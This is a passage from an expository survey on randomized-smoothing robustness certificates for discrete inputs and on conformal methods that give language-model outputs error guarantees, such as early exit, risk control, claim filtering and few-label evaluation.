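The authors call the certificate "tight" because no method that uses only the vote share could prove more. In the one-change example, a classifier reaches the bound if it picks the top class whenever the changed feature shows its original value, and half the time otherwise. The top class then gets 0.8 + 0.1 = 90% of the votes on the original input and 0.2 + 0.4 = 60% on the altered input. With more than two classes, the method is somewhat more conservative than necessary, because a class can win with less than half the votes.

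A real classifier is rarely as vulnerable as the worst case the certificate allows for. Lee and his co-authors checked every possible change of one or two pixels on black-and-white MNIST digits. For one-pixel changes, the certificate covered 92.1% of test digits, and the true figure was 95.4%. For two-pixel changes, it covered 77.4%, and the true figure was 92.6%.

Knowing more about the classifier narrows this gap. If a decision tree reads only one feature, changing two others has no effect, but the general bound must allow for a classifier that depends on both. The paper considers trees over yes/no features that test each feature at most once. Noise then sends an input left or right at each test with known probabilities, and a changed feature affects only one test. An algorithm can work up from the leaves, finding the worst outcome in each subtree for any number of changes and combining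 these outcomes. The result is exact, and no sampling is needed because the vote share is also calculated exactly.

### Results on images and molecules

The MNIST experiment used the same noise as the worked example, keeping each pixel with probability 0.8. On average, the certificate covered 3.46 changed pixels, while the Gaussian certificate covered 1.80 for the same network and 2.38 for one trained with Gaussian noise. For three changed pixels, 53.9% of digits had a correct, certified answer, and for four, 52.4% did. These figures are close because the required vote shares, 99.2% and 99.3%, are almost the same.

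For 53.8% of ImageNet images, the new method gave the correct answer and proved that changing any one colour value would not alter it, compared with 37.2% for Gaussian noise. For seven changed values, still a tiny fraction of the 150,528 in each image, the figures were 17.6% and 13.8%.

The researchers used Bace, a set of 1,513 molecules with one yes/no property to predict, and described each molecule by 1,024 yes/no features. One well-chosen change was always enough to reverse an ordinary decision tree's prediction completely. The smoothed tree was more robust at every level of attack they tested. The exact bound on its predicted probability differed from the general one by an average of 0.358 for one change and 0.402 for two. These differences are very large for a probability, which suggests that the general certificate misses much of a simple model's robustness.

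### What other researchers took from it

Other groups took up parts of the work while Lee was still a doctoral student. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2020), from Microsoft, developed a general theory of which noise suits which measure of change. The theory includes one of Lee's results as a special case. As an introductory example, his paper had used noise drawn evenly from −γ to γ, which gives a radius of γ(2p − 1) when size means the sum of all the changes. Lee and his co-authors considered this radius inadequate because it can never exceed γ, but Yang's group found that this noise worked best for that measure. At a radius of 1, it certified 49% of ImageNet images, compared with 40% for the previous best method. The theory does not cover Lee's certificate for the case where size means the number of changed features.

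*Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues, 2020) used smoothing to defend against corrupted training data. An attacker might, for example, mark spam as legitimate so that a filter learns to let spam through. The method in effect flips training labels at random and takes a vote among the resulting classifiers. It certifies that a prediction would be the same if an attacker had changed up to a given number of labels. On the task of telling dogs from fish, it kept a certified accuracy of 81.3% against an attacker who could reduce an undefended classifier's accuracy to below 1%.

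Rosenfeld's group presented Lee's certificate as an example of smoothing for discrete data. They borrowed mostly the overall method and derived their own formula from a more general inequality. Flipping labels is mathematically the same as flipping yes/no features, so the two formulas can be compared directly. With 20% flips and 90% of the votes, Lee's formula certifies one changed label and theirs certifies none. But theirs needs only a short calculation, and it requires no random sampling for the linear classifiers they used.

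*An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) still describes Gaussian noise as the most common form of randomized smoothing.

### What the certificates cost

To certify a prediction, both the Gaussian and the discrete experiments on neural networks used 100,000 noisy copies of each input. This took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds per ImageNet photograph. Predicting without a certificate requires far fewer copies, and took 0.15 seconds with 100. At one second per evaluation, a large model would take about 28 hours to certify a single input if it ran the copies one after another.

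Smoothing also lowers accuracy, because the network has to classify damaged inputs. In Lee's ImageNet experiment, when the noise kept half the colour values, accuracy on unaltered images was 66.6%, but predictions could be certified against at most two changes. When it kept only a fifth, they could be certified against up to seven, but accuracy fell to 52.4%.

For some measures of change, more computation won't help. Yang and colleagues proved that if every pixel may change by a small amount, no smoothing method that relies only on vote shares can give a useful certificate beyond a radius of roughly 1/√d, where d is the number of input values. For an ImageNet picture, 1/√d is about 0.0026, less than one brightness step, although the theorem leaves a constant factor unspecified. The result does not cover Lee's measure, which counts changed features. Yang and colleagues suggest gathering more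 information about the classifier as one way around the limit. Using such information is also why Lee's decision trees did better than his general bound.

In language, the number of words changed can be a poor measure of how much the meaning changes. Replacing "now" with "not" in "the drug is now safe" changes one word and reverses the meaning. A certificate covering that change would prove that the classifier gives both sentences the same label, so if the label is about safety, the classifier must be wrong on one of them. A harmless paraphrase may replace ten words, far more than any certificate covers. Lee's measure also compares sequences of fixed length position by position, so adding one word at the start of a sentence can count as a change to every word after it.

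## How can a language model's output carry an error guarantee?

Fisch, Schuster and Quach limited how often a model's output is wrong across ordinary inputs, rather than certifying predictions against small changes. Each of their methods uses a calibration set to choose a setting that controls how cautious the model is. They applied this approach to saving computation, to errors that vary in degree, and to open-ended text.

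### Stopping a network early

A language model passes its input through a stack of layers, but an easy input may not need all of them. Earlier researchers had attached small classifiers to the intermediate layers and let the network stop early when one of them gave a high confidence score. They could not guarantee how often stopping early would change the answer. *Consistent Accelerated Inference via Confident Adaptive Transformers* (Schuster, Fisch and colleagues, 2021) lets the user set a limit on that rate in advance. With a 10% limit, the early answer matches the full model's answer at least 90% of the time.

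After each layer, one small classifier makes an early prediction, and another estimates how likely it is to match the final one. The network exits at the first layer where this confidence score is above a threshold. The threshold comes from the calibration set:

1. Run the full model on each calibration input and find the layers whose early prediction differs from the final one.
2. Record the highest confidence score among those layers. Skip the input if every layer agrees with the final prediction.
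3. Choose a threshold from the recorded scores as in split conformal prediction.

A new input can cause a disagreement only if a layer whose prediction differs from the full model's scores above the threshold. Among inputs that have a layer with a differing prediction, this happens at most 10% of the time, so the overall rate is usually lower. The calibration inputs need no labels, because predictions are compared with the full model's output rather than the correct answer. For the same reason, the guarantee does not cover the full model's own mistakes.

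Schuster and colleagues tested the method on a 24-layer model with a 10% target:

| Task | Average layers used | Agreement with the full model | Running time, as a share of the full model's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 9.01 | 94.36% | 55% |
| Topics of news articles | 8.35 | 94.29% | 51% |
| Checking claims against Wikipedia | 15.33 | 93.83% | 87% |
| Rating how similar two sentences are | 17.29 | 92.65% | 98% |

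The savings are large on the two easy tasks and almost disappear on the last one. Exiting early also lowered accuracy, from 94.0% to 90.8% on film reviews. An older rule, which exits when the early classifier gives its answer a probability of at least 90%, agreed with the full model on 98.9% of reviews but used 14.7 layers. That was more agreement than the user had asked for, so calibration could make the model faster by letting it exit earlier.

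Exiting early is harder when generating text, because the model can exit at a different layer for every token (a word or part of a word), and each token affects the ones after it. *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling* (Schuster, Fisch and colleagues, 2022) deals with two complications. The first is that later tokens draw on the internal states of earlier tokens at every layer, and a token that exited at layer 2 has no states above that. The researchers copied its last state to the layers above. In a test, each token exited at the first layer that already gave the full model's choice. An eight-layer model then needed an average of only 1.53 layers per token, and its news summaries' score on ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a reference text, fell only from 38.32 to 38.24.

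The other complication is that the model exits token by token, while users care about the whole text. The researchers therefore measured the loss on whole texts, either as the difference from the full model's text or as the drop in quality measured against a reference. They then looked for the lowest exit threshold that keeps the average loss below a limit δ.

For this they used Learn Then Test, a method by Anastasios Angelopoulos, Stephen Bates and three others. It starts with the strictest threshold and lowers it in steps. At each step it calculates

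p = exp(−2n(δ − m)²),

where n is the number of calibration texts and m is their average loss, if m is below δ. This is the simplest version of the formula, and p limits the chance of measuring a loss as low as m when the true loss is above δ. With 1,000 texts and a limit of 0.1, a measured loss of 0.05 gives p ≈ 0.007, which passes a 5% test. A measured loss of 0.07 gives p ≈ 0.17 and fails, although 0.07 is below the limit. The search ends at the first failure and keeps the last threshold that passed. It can only go wrong if the first bad threshold in the sequence passes by luck, and the chance of that is at most 5%.

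With a limit of 0.05 on the drop in quality, the eight-layer model used an average of 1.73 layers per token for summaries and ran 3.53 times as fast. It ran 2.73 times as fast for English–French translation, but only 1.63 times as fast for question answering, because the answers are so short that reading the input takes much of the time. A stricter limit of 0.02 reduced the speedup for summaries to 1.96 times. These figures come from a confidence measure that computes probabilities for the whole vocabulary after each layer. This roughly doubled the decoder's arithmetic per token on summaries. The model still ran faster only because much of this work can happen in parallel, so a server with no spare capacity might gain less.

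### Errors that are a matter of degree

Split conformal prediction counts an answer as either in the set or missing. But software that outlines a tumour may miss 5% of it or 90%, and a doctor would want to limit the missed share. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, a paper that Fisch and Schuster co-wrote, extended the method to losses like this one. Suppose the loss is never more than B, and a setting λ makes the output more cautious as it rises, for instance by outlining a larger area. The rule is to choose the smallest λ for which

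(n × average calibration loss + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

With 99 examples, losses between 0 and 1 and a 10% target, this becomes (99 × average + 1) / 100 ≤ 0.1, so the losses can add up to at most 9, an average of about 0.091. The added 1 is the worst possible loss for the new case. Even with that loss included, the 100 cases average no more than 0.1, and exchangeability means the new case is no more likely than any other to have a high loss. If the loss is 1 for a missing answer and 0 otherwise, the rule allows nine misses among the 99 examples, the same as split conformal prediction.

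In tests, the rule kept the average error just below the target. On images of gut polyps with a 10% target, the software missed an average of 9.87% of polyp pixels over 1,000 random splits of the data, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. Many individual splits must have exceeded 10%, which the guarantee allows because it covers only the average. On a question-answering task with a target of 0.3, the average loss was 0.2996.

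The proof requires that the loss never rises as the setting becomes more cautious. The missed share of a tumour meets this condition, because a larger outline can't miss more. The share of the outlined area that is healthy tissue can rise or fall as the outline grows, so it doesn't meet the condition. Angelopoulos and colleagues showed that without the condition, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum, whatever the target. They restore the guarantee by replacing each example's loss with its highest value at that setting or any more cautious one, but this may make the chosen setting far too cautious.

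Theorists are still working on this condition. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) splits the original proof into two parts, showing first that the condition makes the procedure stable, meaning roughly that one extra example barely affects the result, and then that stability is enough to control the loss. A stable procedure can therefore have a guarantee without meeting the condition. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) compares the remedy with a less cautious version, which adjusts only the average loss and has a guarantee that holds only as the calibration set grows without limit.

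### Guarantees for open-ended text

Split conformal prediction builds a set of answers by scoring every possible one, which can't be done for X-ray reports because the possible reports are unlimited. *Conformal Language Modeling* (Quach, Fisch and colleagues, 2023) instead builds the set by sampling answers from the model.

1. Draw a candidate text from the model.
2. Reject it if the model gives it too low a probability, adjusted for length, or if it overlaps too much with a candidate already in the set. Otherwise add it.
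3. Stop if the set as a whole looks good enough, judging by its best candidate's probability or by the sum of the probabilities. Otherwise draw again, up to 20 times.

If each draw had an independent 30% chance of being acceptable, seven draws would have a more than 90% chance of including at least one acceptable text, since 0.7⁷ ≈ 0.08. In practice the chance is unknown and differs between prompts, so the method uses Learn Then Test to choose the three thresholds, for quality, overlap and stopping. Because there are many combinations of thresholds, it first uses part of the calibration data to find the promising ones, a step from Bracha Laufer's work.

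The resulting guarantee has two levels:

P( P(the set contains an acceptable text, given the calibration data) ≥ 1 − ε ) ≥ 1 − δ.

The inner probability is over new prompts and the outer one is over calibration sets. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, a hospital can be 95% confident that the thresholds from its own calibration data will work for at least 90% of future X-rays. In split conformal prediction, the 90% is only an average over calibration sets. The stronger guarantee requires fewer misses during calibration. With 100 prompts, a combination of thresholds can miss at most four times, because if the true miss rate were 10%, five or fewer misses would happen by luck 5.8% of the time, which is more than the 5% that δ allows. By comparison, Conformal Risk Control would accept nine misses in 99 prompts.

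Quach and colleagues tested the method on trivia questions, news summaries and chest X-ray reports, and the average miss rate never exceeded the target on any task. On trivia questions, sets built using the model's probabilities were less than half the size, on average across targets, of sets built by always drawing a fixed number of answers. For summaries and reports, the two approaches gave sets of about the same size, but stopping according to the best candidate's probability wasted fewer draws. For one news article, the first acceptable summary was the 19th draw, and by then the set contained eight very similar candidates, so the reader would still have to work out which one was right.

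The method can also select individual sentences from the candidates, with a separate guarantee that all the selected sentences will be correct in a chosen proportion of cases. In one X-ray example, it selected routine statements, such as one describing a normal heart outline, and left out an uncertain finding of scarring.

### What can go wrong

That finding of scarring also shows a weakness in how the experiment defined "acceptable". A draft counted as acceptable if CheXbert, a program that labels reports, gave it the same 14 labels as the radiologist's report. The accepted draft placed the scarring in the right lung, while Quach and colleagues say it should have been the left. CheXbert does not distinguish between sides, so it passed a report that a radiologist would have to correct. The guarantee still holds if the check is too strict, because every text it accepts is acceptable, but here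 the check was too lenient.

The model must also be able to produce an acceptable answer. If, for 15% of prompts, none of 20 draws is acceptable, no thresholds can achieve a 90% success rate. The method will then usually find no valid combination of thresholds and return nothing, and the user will have to choose between a weaker target and a better model.

Quach and colleagues assume that the prompts are independent draws from one fixed population. This rules out conversations, where each prompt depends on the ones before it, and changes in the kinds of questions people ask. For Conformal Risk Control, Angelopoulos and colleagues offer a partial fix that gives more weight to calibration examples of kinds that have become more common. The fix works only if someone can estimate how much more common they are and the relation between inputs and correct answers has stayed the same.

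Even when all these conditions hold, the guarantee is an average over prompts. In *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024) used a conformal filter to remove doubtful claims from machine-written biographies. The remaining text was much less likely to be correct for people who probably appear less often in the model's training data. A user who mostly asks about obscure people would therefore see more errors than the stated rate suggests. No method can guarantee the rate for every prompt without strong assumptions or useless output, so the practical goal is to guarantee it for chosen groups of prompts.

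### Removing claims or drawing better answers

The filter in that test came from *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024). Hashimoto is a former member of Jaakkola's group. The paper objects that a set of whole texts is hard to interpret and act on, and its method instead returns a single answer with the least certain claims removed. Suppose an answer contains four claims with confidence scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3, and only the second is false. Removing it requires a threshold above 0.7, which also removes the true claims scored 0.6 and 0.3. The method finds the lowest safe threshold for each calibration answer and then chooses among these thresholds as in split conformal prediction. It guarantees that the remaining text contains no false claims with at least the chosen probability, counting an empty answer as correct.

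With GPT-4, the filter raised the share of biographies without a false claim from 30% to 80% and the share of correct solutions to maths problems from 75% to 95%, while keeping most of the claims. When Cherian and colleagues applied the filter to medical questions with a 90% target, it kept an average of only 24% of the claims. The tests used different questions, so the figures are not directly comparable, but they suggest that the filter's usefulness depends heavily on how well the confidence scores separate true claims from false ones.

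Cherian and colleagues trained a better confidence score by combining four existing ones, which raised the share of claims kept to 39%. They also let the promised rate vary from prompt to prompt so that at least 70% of the claims usually remain. For a question about the shingles vaccine, a 90% promise required removing almost the whole answer, while a 63% promise left nearly all of it. The varying rates are still reliable, so among answers with a promised rate between 70% and 80%, between 70% and 80% are free of false claims. This also holds within groups that the user specifies, such as medical topics. However, the fuller answer comes with a weaker assurance, and 63% may not be enough for a medical question.

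Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling*, object to removing claims after the model has written them, because what is left can be incoherent or incomplete, especially in a mathematical argument where each step depends on the last. Their method draws several whole answers and keeps those whose combined confidence, the product of their claims' scores, is high enough. For example, three claims scored 0.9 each give about 0.73. The model can also decline to answer, which counts as correct and becomes more likely as fewer answers pass. To calibrate the threshold, they adapt Conformal Risk Control, including its remedy for losses that can rise.

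On maths problems, Mohri and Hashimoto's filter left many solutions incomplete once the target reached about 60%. Emmenegger and colleagues' method returned more complete solutions as the target rose, but it also declined to answer more often. The results for biographies were mixed. With refusals included, the language model used as a judge rated the filtered text better, and when the new method did answer, its biographies were slightly less likely to be error-free. The new method is therefore the better choice when a partial answer is useless, as in a proof, but a biography with three correct sentences may be more useful than a refusal.

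### From stopping a network to stopping a train of thought

Schuster and Fisch's collaborators at MIT returned to the question of when a model can stop. Reasoning models write a long series of steps before they answer, and many of these steps may be unnecessary. In *Thought calibration* (2025), Jaakkola, Bates and others used small classifiers, called probes, to decide when the model has reasoned long enough. On problems like those in the calibration data, this removed up to 60% of the reasoning text without reducing performance. A probe that predicted whether the answer was correct was overconfident, because the test included problems that the model could not solve. The early-exit work of 2021 avoided this by predicting agreement with the full model, which is possible even when the full model is wrong.

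The researchers also tried the probes on standard maths and science tests, which may differ from the calibration data and so fall outside the guarantee. *Online Reasoning Calibration* (2026) adapts the probe to each problem. Whenever the score is too low to stop, the method updates the probe slightly, treating the current step as too early to stop. It chooses the stopping threshold with Learn Then Test, and runs the same updates during calibration so that the threshold accounts for them. The calibration problems must still resemble the new ones for the guarantee to hold.

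### Evaluating a model with few human labels

At Google DeepMind, Fisch moved from guarantees for individual outputs to estimating a model's average score. Human grading is slow and expensive, while automatic grading is cheap but may be biased. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and three others introduced in 2023, combines human and automatic grades. Suppose an automatic grader marks 80% of 10,000 answers as correct. On 200 of those answers that people also graded, it marks 82% as correct and the people mark 75%. The automatic figure is 7 points too high on that sample, so the corrected estimate for all the answers is 73%. A confidence interval around that estimate accounts for the uncertainty in both samples.

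In *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (2024), Fisch and five colleagues divide the answers into groups and make the correction within each one. This helps if, for example, the grader is reliable on history questions but scores maths answers too high. In *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025), Fisch, Angelopoulos and three others study how to divide a budget between cheap and expensive graders.

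Other papers on evaluation, including *CollabEval* (2026) and *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (2026), cite the stratified method. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) also cites it, along with GLIDE, a software library for prediction-powered inference. GLIDE is evidence of practical interest in the general method, but credit for that method belongs first to the 2023 paper, which Fisch did not write.
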